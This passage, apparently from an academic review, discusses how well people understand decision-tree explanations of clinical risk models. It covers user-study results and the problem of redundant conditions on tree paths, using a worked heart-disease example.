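Researchers have tested how people cope with such models by asking them to answer questions about a tree or a set of rules, and recording their speed and accuracy. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, ran the most detailed of these experiments on the structure of trees. They wrote 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Sixty-nine people took part, and 52 of them answered everything. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

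| Task | What the respondent had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of one animal | 97.6% |
| Explain | Decide which features would have to change, or stay the same, for an animal to get a different class | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% |

The most important factor was how far down the tree respondents had to read to answer the question. In the classification task, reading further down significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18. It did not affect accuracy, because respondents made few mistakes on this task at any depth.

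Respondents also rated whole trees for comprehensibility. Across 11 trees, the average difficulty rating correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with depth (0.57). Among trees with the same number of leaves, depth had no consistent effect. The number of leaves is therefore a reasonable guide to how hard a small tree is to understand as a whole. It is much less useful for judging the effort of following one patient's path, because a tree with many leaves may still have a short path for most patients.

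These results probably overstate how well patients would do. The respondents were computing researchers, staff and students, most of whom had studied data mining, and the questions needed only elementary biology. Even so, the students got only 64% of the discovery questions right, against 89% for the data-mining experts. On average, respondents rated every tree easier than "difficult to comprehend", so the experiment did not find the size at which trees become unmanageable. Piltaver and colleagues call for tests in fields with more numbers, such as medicine.

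How easily a person can follow a model depends on its layout as well as its size. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared trees with decision tables and two kinds of written rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, with the outcome for each combination. Business students with no experience of any of the formats classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly faster, more accurate and more confident with tables, and preferred them. *RuleMatrix* (2018) notes that other studies disagree, but the finding is still evidence against assuming that a diagram is the clearest way to present a tree's rules to a beginner.

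Lage and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length from those of new concepts. They studied decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, and wrote the rules about fictional aliens who needed recipes or medicines so that differences in prior knowledge would not affect the results. Each participant predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether it would still be correct if one fact changed. The lists had 2, 5 or 10 lines in one experiment, and between one and five extra concepts in another.

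Each extra concept added about six seconds to the response time. Each extra line added about one second, an effect that was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same condition in several lines made little difference. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept's definition was written into the rules than when it was named and defined on a separate line. If the same is true of clinical trees, replacing several measurements with a single named score could shorten a path without making it quicker to follow for someone who has to look up the score.

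None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues kept only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions and did not pause for long partway through. They did this mainly to exclude people who were rushing for the payment, but they may also have excluded people who found the rules hard, and patients are not screened this way before being given an explanation in a clinic.

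Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict a neural network's output using a decision tree, a list of weights to multiply and add, or both. Weights helped most with a wine quality task, and trees helped most with a mushroom task, where the features combined less linearly. The mushroom tree was also more complex than the wine tree, so the study does not isolate the effect of size. Participants predicted less accurately when they had to remember a tree than when they could look at it, and they found it harder to work out how to change the network's output than to predict it.

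### A tree that appears one question at a time

POTTER (Predictive OpTimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) is hard to reconcile with the idea that trees are interpretable because people can see and follow them. The calculator uses optimal classification trees to estimate a patient's risk of death and complications after an emergency operation. Its trees are too large to print, so surgeons use them through a phone app. They answer one question at a time, each answer determines the next question, and the app displays the estimated risk at the end.

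Much of the tree's interpretability remains when it is used for a single patient. The surgeon answers only the questions on one path, and Piltaver and colleagues' results suggest that the length of this path matters more than the number of leaves elsewhere in the tree. The surgeon also knows which facts went into the estimate and can notice if one is wrong or if the app never asked about something important.

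The surgeon no longer sees the rest of the tree. On a full tree of depth ten, one patient's path includes 10 of the 1,023 questions, or about 1%. To learn whether a different answer would have changed the risk, the surgeon has to go back and enter it, which may lead to a new series of questions. Patterns across patients are even harder to find. A reader of a printed pneumonia tree might notice that it gives patients with asthma a lower risk, as in Lipton's example, and ask why, but an app user would discover this only by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma.

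A black-box model could have the same interface, with a few well-chosen questions followed by a number, and the surgeon could not tell from the screen which kind of model was behind it. But the developer of a tree can publish every question and leaf, and a specialist can then use a computer to search the tree for odd or dangerous rules. The person at the bedside has only a local explanation, so global interpretability for a tree of this size depends on the developer publishing it and someone doing the search.

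### When a tree is too short

A smaller tree is not always a better explanation. The smallest possible tree has one leaf. For the ADHERE registry, it would give every patient the same 4.2% risk of dying in hospital, without showing why some patients are at higher risk than others.

The later CART tree for the Busselton records comes close to this for most people. It labels a 50-year-old who smokes and has high blood pressure "low risk" based on age alone. That path is easy to follow and accurately describes the model, but the patient could wrongly conclude that smoking is unrelated to heart disease. Even in a small tree, paths may be longer than necessary. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that they can contain any number of unnecessary conditions.

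Piltaver and colleagues warn that using size as a proxy for comprehensibility can produce models that are too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible. Lage and colleagues review earlier studies that are consistent with this warning. In a 2013 study of a recommendation system, people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how it worked, and two other studies found that larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. But a 2015 study of clinical decision support found that very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance, while short or absent explanations had the opposite effects.

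A strict size limit can also reduce accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. On the COMPAS criminal justice records, Nemecek and colleagues found that a CART tree of depth four was just under 67% accurate, compared with just over 68% for a large ensemble of trees. Their own shallow tree, designed to avoid very inaccurate leaves, scored below 65%. They recovered most of the difference by adding a separate black-box model to each leaf. In most cases the tree and the black-box model agree, and the tree remains a valid explanation. In the rest, the tree's path leads to a different prediction from the one the combined model gives.

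## What the path to a leaf explains

A patient's path accurately records how they reached a leaf, but some of its conditions may make no difference to the prediction. The six-leaf example tree in Sivaprasad and colleagues shows how. Its first question is about heavy smoking and its second about high cholesterol, and a "yes" to either leads straight to a "high risk" leaf. The tree then splits the remaining people by body mass index (BMI), with a final question about HDL cholesterol for those with a healthy BMI and about alcohol for the rest.

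Sivaprasad and colleagues follow a patient called Mr Bender through this tree. He reaches a high-risk leaf by meeting four conditions: he is not a heavy smoker, his cholesterol is not high, his BMI is unhealthy, and he drinks more than 124.5 ml a day. The first two would be odd reasons to predict heart disease, and his BMI and drinking are enough to guarantee the label without them. If he smoked heavily or had high cholesterol, the tree would still label him high risk, but after fewer tests.

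The same check is possible for all six paths:

| Path | Predicted class | Conditions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy smoker | High | Heavy smoker |
| Not a heavy smoker, high cholesterol | High | High cholesterol |
| Not a heavy smoker, cholesterol not high, healthy BMI, high HDL | High | Healthy BMI, high HDL |
| Not a heavy smoker, cholesterol not high, unhealthy BMI, alcohol above 124.5 ml | High | Unhealthy BMI, alcohol above 124.5 ml |
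| Not a heavy smoker, cholesterol not high, healthy BMI, HDL not high | Low | All four |
| Not a heavy smoker, cholesterol not high, unhealthy BMI, alcohol 124.5 ml or less | Low | All four |

Of the 11 conditions on the four high-risk paths, 5 are redundant. The low-risk paths have no redundant conditions, because a person is labelled low-risk only if every route to the high-risk label has been ruled out. "Not a heavy smoker" is therefore a real reason for a low-risk prediction, but not for Mr Bender's high-risk one.

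### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

A path explanation lists every condition on the patient's path. Some smaller set S of those conditions may be sufficient for the predicted class c, which means that

κ(x) = c for every possible patient x who meets all the conditions in S

where κ(x) is the class that the tree gives to x. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one condition would make it insufficient. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if its full list of conditions is not minimal.

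Sivaprasad and colleagues describe a local explanation as "a set of necessary conditions", but the conditions on a path are jointly sufficient for the leaf's label and need not be necessary for it. None of Mr Bender's four conditions is necessary for a high-risk label, since a heavy smoker can get that label without meeting any of them.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values could change the predicted class if everything else about the patient stayed the same. Mr Bender's alcohol intake is one such set, because the tree would label him low risk if he drank 124.5 ml or less. His real risk might not change in the same way as the label.

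If Mr Bender's BMI were healthy, the tree would test his HDL cholesterol, which is not on his current path. If his HDL is not high, the healthy BMI would be enough to change the label. If it is high, he would reach another high-risk leaf, so both BMI and HDL would have to change. His path alone does not show which case applies. Izza and colleagues also define contrastive explanations for the path itself, which ignore features the path does not test. For his path, these are {alcohol} and {BMI}, although changing BMI alone may not be enough to change the label.

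Every minimal sufficient set includes at least one feature from every contrastive set. Otherwise, changing only features outside the sufficient set could change the class, so the set would not be sufficient. The contrastive sets for Mr Bender's path are {alcohol} and {BMI}, so the only minimal sufficient set is {alcohol, BMI}.

If his HDL is high, then high HDL and heavy drinking form a second minimal sufficient set for his full record. A person with both gets the high-risk label whatever their BMI, although no path in the tree matches that rule. Izza and colleagues exclude such explanations when explaining a path because they give little insight into why the patient reached that leaf.

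### Removing redundant conditions

Izza and colleagues give a simple procedure for reducing a path to a minimal sufficient set:

1. Start with all the features on the path. Treat every other feature as free, meaning that it can take any value.
2. Free one feature on the path as well.
3. Search the tree from the top. At a question about a free feature, follow every branch. At any other question, follow only branches that are compatible with the conditions on the path.
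4. If the search reaches a leaf with a different class, put the feature back. If not, leave it free for good.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the next feature, until each has had one turn.

For Mr Bender, the procedure runs as follows:

| Feature freed | Classes the search can reach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | High | Drop |
| Cholesterol | High | Drop |
| BMI | High and low | Keep |
| Alcohol | High and low | Keep |

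Features dropped earlier must still be allowed to take any value in later searches, because two conditions may each be removable alone but not together. If a path has several conditions on one feature, such as two cut-offs for age, the procedure keeps or drops them as a group. Each search visits each part of the tree at most once, so the total work grows no faster than the size of the tree times the number of features.

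The result is minimal but may not be the shortest possible explanation, because a path can have several minimal feature sets of different sizes. In a tree for an insurance dataset, one path of length 10 had 39 such sets, each with two to four features. The order in which the procedure tests the features can determine which set it finds. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, as is finding the best possible tree.

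### Why a better tree may not help

Redundant conditions might seem to be a sign of a badly built tree, but for some rules no tree can avoid them. Izza and colleagues prove this with the OR function,

f(x₁, …, x_m) = x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ … ∨ x_m

which equals 1 if at least one of m yes-or-no features is present. A clinical equivalent would be a rule that calls a patient high risk if they have any one of m warning signs.

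Suppose a tree computes this function exactly. Any one sign is enough for high risk, so a "yes" to the first question ends in a high-risk leaf. A "no" leaves the same problem with m − 1 signs. This repeats until one sign is left, and a patient who has only that sign reaches a high-risk leaf after m − 1 answers of "no" and one "yes". The path has m conditions, but the last is sufficient on its own. This is true for any order of questions and any method of growing the tree, so it also holds for the smallest possible tree.

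With five signs, the five high-risk paths have 15 conditions in total, 10 of them redundant. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives an earlier, similar example in which the signs count only in pairs. Its tree has a path with a condition for every sign, although two of those conditions are enough to determine the prediction.

Mr Bender's tree has the same problem. When heavy smoking is the only reason a person is labelled high-risk, their path has no redundant conditions only if smoking is the first question. Likewise, when high cholesterol is the only reason, cholesterol must be the first question. They cannot both come first, so every tree that makes these predictions has a path with redundant conditions.

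The theorem shows that such rules exist but does not show that they are common in medicine. A tree has no redundancy only if every path is a minimal sufficient set, and Izza and colleagues argue more generally that few functions can be represented by such a tree.

### How often paths are redundant

Izza and colleagues measured how common redundancy is in practice by growing trees from 67 public datasets. They used the commercial version of optimal classification trees, with a maximum depth of six, and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), an older program, with pruning switched on. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in the optimal classification trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees. For some datasets, the figure was above 85%.

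They also calculated the share of the feature space (all possible combinations of feature values) that leads to a redundant path. The averages were 20.1% and 37.7%. The calculation gives a rare or impossible combination the same weight as a common one, so these percentages are not shares of patients.

The earlier paper by Izza and colleagues gives results for two heart disease datasets, each with about 300 records:

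| Dataset and program | Leaves | Redundant paths | Average share of features that are redundant on those paths | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart-c, optimal classification tree | 22 | 36% | 22% | 65% |
| heart-c, ITI | 8 | 87% | 34% | 75% |
| heart-h, optimal classification tree | 19 | 31% | 24% | 59% |
| heart-h, ITI | 13 | 61% | 32% | 77% |

On both datasets, the smaller tree was more accurate but also had a higher share of redundant paths. In the smallest tree, seven of the eight paths were redundant. Limiting a tree's size keeps its paths short, but these results give no reason to expect that it makes every remaining condition relevant.

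Trees designed to be as small as possible had the same problem. Izza and colleagues found that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant in each of four published trees from GOSDT and its predecessor. On the Monk 2 dataset, the figure was 55% for the GOSDT tree and 62% for the larger CART tree. This is a small sample, and three of the four trees are for artificial puzzles or tic-tac-toe.

Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other papers, and each had at least one redundant path. In one tree from a medical application, 65% of the 20 paths were redundant. Another problem in that tree was a path with contradictory conditions, so no patient could follow it.

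In the first tree in the 1984 CART book, for the San Diego heart attack patients, two of the four paths are redundant, meaning they include a condition that the prediction doesn't need. The tree labels patients with low blood pressure high risk. Among the others, it labels younger patients low risk, and older patients high risk only if they have sinus tachycardia. An older patient with adequate blood pressure and no tachycardia reaches a low-risk leaf by a path that includes being older. Someone reading the path as a list of reasons would conclude that being older helped make the patient low risk, but a younger patient with the same blood pressure would also be low risk.

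### How much redundancy matters

From these results, Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability means having succinct explanations. Marques-Silva also lists the interpretability of trees among the field's misconceptions. But brevity is only one part of interpretability. A redundant path is still visible, gives the right prediction, and is easy to trace by hand, and two extra conditions add little to Mr Bender's reading time.

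More seriously, redundant conditions can mislead. A doctor might spend time discussing a finding that had no effect on the label, or a patient might think that not smoking had counted against him. The results therefore cast much more doubt on whether a path gives the reasons for a prediction than on whether a person can follow the path.

A second reply is that redundancy is easy to remove. On a laptop, the procedure took an average of 0.06 seconds per optimal classification tree and 0.29 seconds per ITI tree, and the slowest tree took 5.4 seconds. A developer could run it once and store a shortened explanation for every leaf. This is a good practical answer, but it concedes part of the original claim, because if a tree needs a second procedure to identify the reasons for its predictions, its structure is not a complete explanation by itself. The procedure is at least exact, unlike a second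 model that only approximates the tree.

Shortening the rules also has a drawback. Each patient follows exactly one full path but may meet more than one shortened rule. A heavy smoker with high cholesterol, for example, meets two of the high-risk rules in Mr Bender's tree. Overlapping rules never give conflicting labels, because each rule guarantees its class, but the overlap matters if the tree also reports a risk.

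The most important objection for clinical use is that a condition that is redundant for the class may still change the leaf risk. In an extreme case, the ADHERE tree, used as a classifier, would predict survival for everyone, so every condition on every path would be redundant, although mortality ranges from 2.1% to 21.9% across its leaves. Izza and colleagues exclude trees that give everyone the same class, but the problem also arises when a tree predicts two classes. A small tree in their 2020 paper predicts from the weather whether to play tennis. If the outlook is overcast, it predicts "play" whatever the humidity, but humidity determines which of two "play" leaves the day belongs to, and one of them has a confidence of only 83.3%.

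If every leaf has a different risk, no feature on a path is redundant for the exact risk, because giving the feature a value that breaks its condition sends the patient to a leaf with a different risk. Redundancy therefore depends on how coarse the output is. The experiments with optimal classification trees fit this pattern, with only 1% of paths redundant for a dataset of letters (26 classes) and none for a dataset of handwritten digits (ten classes). The high percentages are a problem for trees that report "high risk" or "low risk", but they do not apply to trees that report a different risk for each leaf.

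Marques-Silva offers a middle course for numerical predictions. Two outputs count as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance δ:

|ρ(x) − ρ(v)| ≤ δ

Here v is the patient in question, x is any other possible patient, and ρ is the predicted number. Ebell's 72-year-old patient, with a creatinine of 1.8, reached the ADHERE leaf with 12.4% mortality. With a creatinine of 2.75 or more, he would have reached the leaf with 21.9%, a difference of 9.5 percentage points. Creatinine therefore belongs in his explanation at a tolerance of 5 points, but at 10 points it is redundant as long as the conditions on urea nitrogen and blood pressure stay in the explanation. Choosing the tolerance is a clinical judgement about which differences in risk matter.

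Until someone makes that choice, it is safest to use the minimal set to give the reasons for a label and the full path to describe the patients from whom the risk was calculated. For Mr Bender, unhealthy BMI and heavy drinking explain "high risk", but any percentage shown beside the label would come only from people who also did not smoke heavily or have high cholesterol.

Marques-Silva also notes the criticism that logical explanations take unrealistic patients into account. For example, HDL is one component of total cholesterol, so no one's HDL can exceed their total. The removal procedure might keep a condition only because dropping it would include such an impossible patient. Excluding these patients could shorten explanations but would never make a redundant condition necessary, so in this respect the published figures understate redundancy.

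Another option is to accept a set of conditions that makes the predicted class very likely but not certain. The probability then depends on the assumed population. Suppose all the answers in Mr Bender's tree were independent and equally likely. Drinking more than 124.5 ml would then lead to a high-risk label 15 times in 16, but the tree would label 14 in 16 people high risk anyway, so the condition explains much less than the 15 in 16 suggests. A useful probability would have to be based on the patients who will use the tree.

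### One patient's path or all the rules

Sivaprasad and colleagues generated local and global explanations in words. The local explanation for Mr Bender describes his path through the tree. The global explanation lists the tree's four high-risk rules and states that he meets the fourth. It leaves out the low-risk rules because anyone who meets none of the four is low risk.

The local explanation is shorter than the global list, with 4 conditions instead of 11, or 2 instead of 6 after removing the redundant ones. But it applies only to people on the same path. From the global list, Mr Bender can also see that heavy smoking or high cholesterol would be enough for a high-risk label, and he can work out the prediction for a relative with different habits.

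The global list also matters when he changes his habits. If he cuts his drinking to 100 ml a day, the tree labels him low risk, and all four conditions on his new path are necessary. One of them is not smoking heavily, which was irrelevant to his old label. The minimal explanation for "high risk" therefore leaves out conditions he would need to meet to keep a "low risk" label. The global list includes them, but such a list is practical only for small trees.

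Sivaprasad and colleagues moved any condition that contradicts common expectations about heart disease to the end of the sentence, after the words "even if". For example, Mr Bender is at high risk because of his BMI and drinking, even if he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. Here, the conditions after "even if" happen to be exactly the redundant ones.

The rule for people with high HDL gives high HDL as the reason for high risk, "even if" the person doesn't smoke heavily, doesn't have high cholesterol and has a healthy BMI. But the prediction depends on the healthy BMI. With an unhealthy one, the same person would be low risk if they drank 124.5 ml or less. The "even if" wording is therefore misleading, because it implies that BMI makes no difference. Readers in the experiment also had trouble with the "even if" clauses. A developer could avoid the error in this rule by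 using the removal procedure, rather than medical expectations, to decide which conditions go after "even if".

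## What non-expert readers understood in experiments

Someone who doesn't know what HDL cholesterol is may not understand even a short path without redundant conditions. Whether a tree explains a risk to a patient also depends on what the patient knows and expects. To examine this, Sivaprasad and colleagues showed members of the public explanations from their Busselton heart disease trees, asked them how well they understood each explanation, and tested them on it.

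### The Busselton experiment

The researchers recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded one who had rushed. The other 49 each read about five patients. For each patient, the first page listed facts such as age, weight, blood pressure, smoking, drinking and cholesterol, and participants ticked those they thought would help an AI system predict heart disease. The second page gave the system's prediction (high or low risk) with an explanation. Participants then ticked the facts they thought had influenced the prediction and rated the explanation.

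Four of the five explanations described trees in words, with an easy and a hard version of both the local and the global explanation. The easy versions came from trees with six leaves, and the hard versions came from trees with nine or ten. The hard versions also included "even if" clauses for conditions that clash with common beliefs about heart disease. The fifth explanation listed features from most to least important using SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature contributed to one prediction.

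The test score was the share of features that a participant classified wrongly:

D_c = d(V, C) / N

Here V is the participant's second set of ticks, C is the correct set, d is the number of features on which the two sets differ, and N is the total number of features, 11. Leaving out a relevant feature and ticking an irrelevant one each count as one mistake. The correct set was every feature on the path for a local explanation and every feature in the tree for a global one.

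| Explanation | Leaves in the tree | Rated completeness | Rated understandability | Error | Features wrong, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 6 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| Local, easy | 6 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Local, hard | 9 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Global, easy | 6 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| Global, hard | 10 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 3.3 |

The ratings run from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", so the average participant came close to agreeing that they understood each explanation. But participants made about four times as many mistakes with the hard global explanation as with the easy local one, even though they rated the hard global one most understandable. The differences in error between local and global explanations, and between easy and hard ones, were statistically significant, but the differences in rated understandability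 were not. Participants noticed that the global explanations were wordier, but this did not lower their other ratings.

### Which facts readers missed

Most of the mistakes were omissions. With the hard global explanation, the 49 participants made 161 mistakes, and in 139 of them they left out a feature that was in the tree. They made the most mistakes on blood fats. Thirty-five left out triglycerides, 31 left out total cholesterol, and 15 ticked HDL cholesterol, which was not in the tree. With the easy global explanation, 37 participants left out HDL cholesterol, the most common single mistake in the experiment.

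Sivaprasad and colleagues think many participants chose the wrong cholesterol feature because they weren't paying attention or did not know the medical terms. The features would have been easy to confuse, since the list included total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, triglycerides, and the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol, and one patient had high cholesterol, normal HDL and a high ratio. However, confusion between similar names explains only some of the errors. Of the 37 people who left out HDL with the easy global explanation, at most 14 ticked total cholesterol or the ratio instead. The other 23 or more ticked neither, so they may have overlooked HDL or decided that it did not matter.

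Prior beliefs caused a second group of errors. In the hard versions, about half or more of the participants left out the features introduced by "even if". The researchers attribute this to the phrase's ambiguity. A reader could reasonably take "even if" to mean that a fact makes no difference, which is true of the redundant conditions on Mr Bender's path. But the scoring counted every feature on a path as relevant, so some participants may have lost marks even though they understood the logic correctly.

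### Problems with the test

The scoring also put global explanations at a disadvantage. Participants had to tick the features that influenced the prediction for one patient, but the correct answer was every feature in the tree. Someone who found the rule that applied to the patient and ticked only its features would have scored badly. A global explanation also has more features to get right. But this does not explain the whole difference. The error counts imply that participants left out at most 16% of the relevant features with the easy local explanation, 25% with the easy global one, and at least 35% with the hard global one.

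The scoring also wrongly treated gender as a relevant feature. Each tree covered only men or only women, so none could split on gender, yet 23 people lost a mark for leaving it out of the hard global explanation. Removing gender from the calculation makes little difference, and error still rises from 0.06 to 0.28.

The understandability rating and the test also measured different things. Participants rated whether they understood "how the model would behave for another patient", but the test had no questions about another patient. A global explanation contains information about other patients, so a high rating for it may have been justified. The completeness rating is a fairer comparison, because participants rated whether the explanation helped them completely understand why the system made its prediction. That rating barely changed either, staying between 0.63 and 0.69 while error rose.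 There was probably a gap between how well people felt they understood and how well they did, but the experiment does not measure its size precisely.

All participants saw the SHAP explanation first, when the task was new to them, so practice could explain why they did better with the easy local explanation of the same tree. The difference in error between the two explanations was not statistically significant.

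The makeup of the sample also limits how far the results apply to patients. Forty of the 49 participants were aged 18 to 30 and only one was over 40, while the trees were for people aged 60 to 84. The researchers did not recruit patients, and English was not the first language of 61% of the participants. People who take cholesterol medication might know the terms better and would have more reason to read carefully. Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge that the age difference may have biased the ratings, and plan to repeat the study with a representative group of patients.

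The second problem is that the trees were based on small samples, of between 108 and 382 records. Small samples are more likely to produce odd rules, which were the reason for the "even if" clauses. Some of the confusion may therefore have come from weak trees, which better wording would not have fixed.

### Preferences and groups of readers

Participants differed in ways the average ratings don't show. Sivaprasad and colleagues divided them into three groups using k-means, a method that sorts people with similar scores into a chosen number of groups. Eleven people gave the local explanations the highest ratings for completeness and understandability. Twenty-two rated global explanations highest, but with smaller differences. The remaining 16 strongly preferred global explanations but criticised their wording, and made fewer mistakes with these explanations than the group of 22 did. All three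 groups made more mistakes with global explanations than with local ones.

This is weak evidence that there are three kinds of reader. K-means always returns the number of groups the analyst asks for, and the researchers grouped people partly by their ratings, so the groups were bound to rate the explanations differently. Participants' backgrounds did not clearly explain which group they belonged to, so a clinic could not use these results to predict which explanation a patient would want. Giving patients the type they prefer would not ensure that they understood it either, since most participants preferred the type they made more mistakes with.

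### Reading too much into a tree

Readers also need to know what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this understanding in 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The researchers trained two models on diabetes records and presented them as tools for predicting several chronic diseases. Ninety-nine participants saw explanations of a decision tree that used three measurements, and the other 101 saw explanations of a logistic regression.

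Each participant saw four types of explanation: the model itself, a ranking of its features by importance, a chart of how the prediction changed with two of the features, and a counterfactual, which gave the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle one statement but, according to the researchers, not the other.

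| Explanation | Correct on the statement it could settle |
|---|---|
| Chart of two features | 85% |
| Ranking of features | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

One statement participants had to judge was that, according to the tree, raising a person's blood pressure to 130 with everything else unchanged would move them from low to high risk. A reader only has to follow the tree again with the new value to check this. About half of the participants got such questions right, compared with the third expected from guessing among the three answers. That figure combines people who saw a tree diagram with people who saw an equation, but the researchers' statistical analysis found almost no difference between the two groups.

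In Piltaver and colleagues' experiment on tree size, respondents correctly answered 88% of questions about which features would have to change for an animal to get a different class, compared with 50% for a similar type of question in Xuan and colleagues' experiment. The two figures are not directly comparable because the trees and questions were different. The 50% is also only a rough estimate of how well the public can answer such questions, since Xuan and colleagues asked each person just one about the model itself. Most of Piltaver and colleagues' respondents, however, had studied data mining, and the claim that anyone can follow a small tree rests partly on results from people with that kind of background.

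Participants did worse on statements that the explanations could not settle. They did best with counterfactuals, at 39%, and significantly worse with the model itself. The statement for the tree diagram was that blood pressure had the most impact on a particular person's prediction. People tended to assume that the feature at the top of a tree is the most important, but the top question may not matter for every patient, as with heavy smoking in Mr Bender's tree.

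This question is partly unfair to readers. Someone who can see the whole tree can work out which single changes would alter the prediction, so "cannot infer" is not obviously the right answer. "Most impact" has no fixed meaning, and "true" could be reasonable under some definitions. But the mistake could matter in a clinic, where a patient who thinks the question at the top of the tree is the main reason for their risk might worry about the wrong thing.

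Among participants who saw the model itself, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who realised that they could not tell. Participants drew unsupported conclusions from the tree more often than from the logistic regression across all four types of explanation. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a model that looks easy to understand leads people to draw more of these conclusions.

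In this experiment, unlike the Busselton one, ratings partly matched test results. Participants rated the model itself hardest to understand, and they scored lowest with it on the statements that an explanation could settle. They found the chart and the ranking easiest and scored best with them, but were also especially likely to draw unsupported conclusions from these. Ratings may therefore show whether readers can follow an explanation, but they give little evidence of whether readers know its limits.

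### Education and numeracy

People with more education scored higher on both types of statement in Xuan and colleagues' experiment. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics also did slightly better on statements that the explanation could settle, averaging 2.74 correct out of four compared with 2.46 for others. Surprisingly, people who did better on a short test of reading graphs did slightly worse on these statements. The researchers do not establish why, but the result gives reason to doubt that skill with ordinary charts carries over to tree diagrams and equations.

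Interviews give a better idea of which numbers cause difficulty. For *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area without technical knowledge of AI. Almost all understood accuracy when it meant how often a system was right. Many struggled with a margin of error, and some needed the interviewer to explain what it meant for a prediction to be uncertain. Even after an explanation, some misunderstood a graph of the data used to train the system. A developer might add such information to a leaf to show how reliable its prediction is. The Busselton explanations expressed probability and confidence in words, but Sivaprasad and colleagues did not test how people understood those words.

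### Diagrams, text and tables

Jin and colleagues also asked what people thought of decision trees. They printed 12 kinds of explanation on cards and asked participants to choose and combine the most useful ones for four situations: pricing a house, checking their diabetes risk, buying a self-driving car, and studying birds for an exam. Some people liked the tree and called it the most logical explanation, and one said it showed how to improve a health result. Others found it confusing or said it had too much information, although it had only two features and two layers of questions.

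The clearest complaints came from the bird task, where the system classified photographs, so they may not apply equally to a tree based on blood tests. Jin and colleagues do not report how many people were confused, and the interviews recorded opinions rather than testing whether participants could use the tree. Still, the complaints show that a tree small enough for a researcher to find trivial can put off some members of the public.

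Many participants looked only at the branch that applied to them, which suggests that they would treat even a complete tree as a local explanation. Jin and colleagues recommend highlighting that branch. Some people mistook written rules for instructions that humans had given the AI. A patient who made this mistake with a CART tree might think doctors had chosen its cut-offs, when the software had calculated them from past records.

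The best format may depend on the audience. In Huysmans and colleagues' experiment, business students did best with decision tables. Jin and colleagues removed their table of rules after the first five interviews because participants found it hard to interpret. Participants also said a tree would be difficult to explain to their families, while written rules sounded more like an explanation from a person.

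*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) compared these formats more directly, using a simulated self-driving car and 231 people recruited online. Participants watched four short clips of the car on a motorway and predicted what it would do next. They then repeated the task with an explanation of how the car made decisions, which was either a tree diagram, a basic written description, a simplified description, or a computer program. All four described the same rules, and driving requires no medical vocabulary, so the experiment mainly compares formats.

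People who saw the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than those who saw the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those who saw the basic text. But participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree, so, as in the Busselton experiment, the explanation that led to the best test results did not get the highest rating. Participants rated both the tree and the texts easier to use than the program.

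The results for people with little computer science experience are harder to interpret because two reports of the experiment describe them differently. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), the earlier report, states that these people predicted better with simplified text than with the tree. The 2023 report describes only a relative improvement. Only 46 of the 231 participants had any computer science experience, so it would be surprising if text were better for nearly everyone else while the tree was better overall. A more cautious conclusion is that the tree's advantage was smaller for people with less experience. This is a reason to test a tree diagram against plain text with patients before choosing either.

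### Expectations and goals

Another way to explain a surprising prediction, without "even if", is to state the likely expectation first and then explain why the tree's prediction differs. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*. In one example, about a child applying for a nursery place, they first state that children with good current childcare are usually more likely to go on the waiting list (54%) than to get priority (11%). They then explain that children with good childcare are almost certain to get priority if they are of average health and their parents have challenging jobs.

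Participants generally rated these explanations at least as highly as a plain description of the path, and found them especially valuable when they had expected a different prediction from the tree. This approach seems clearer than "even if" because it includes both what the reader might have expected and which other facts changed the result. But Maruf and colleagues measured people's views of the explanations, and the Busselton results show why good ratings don't establish that people understood them. The researchers also inferred the expectations from data, and do not claim that participants held them.

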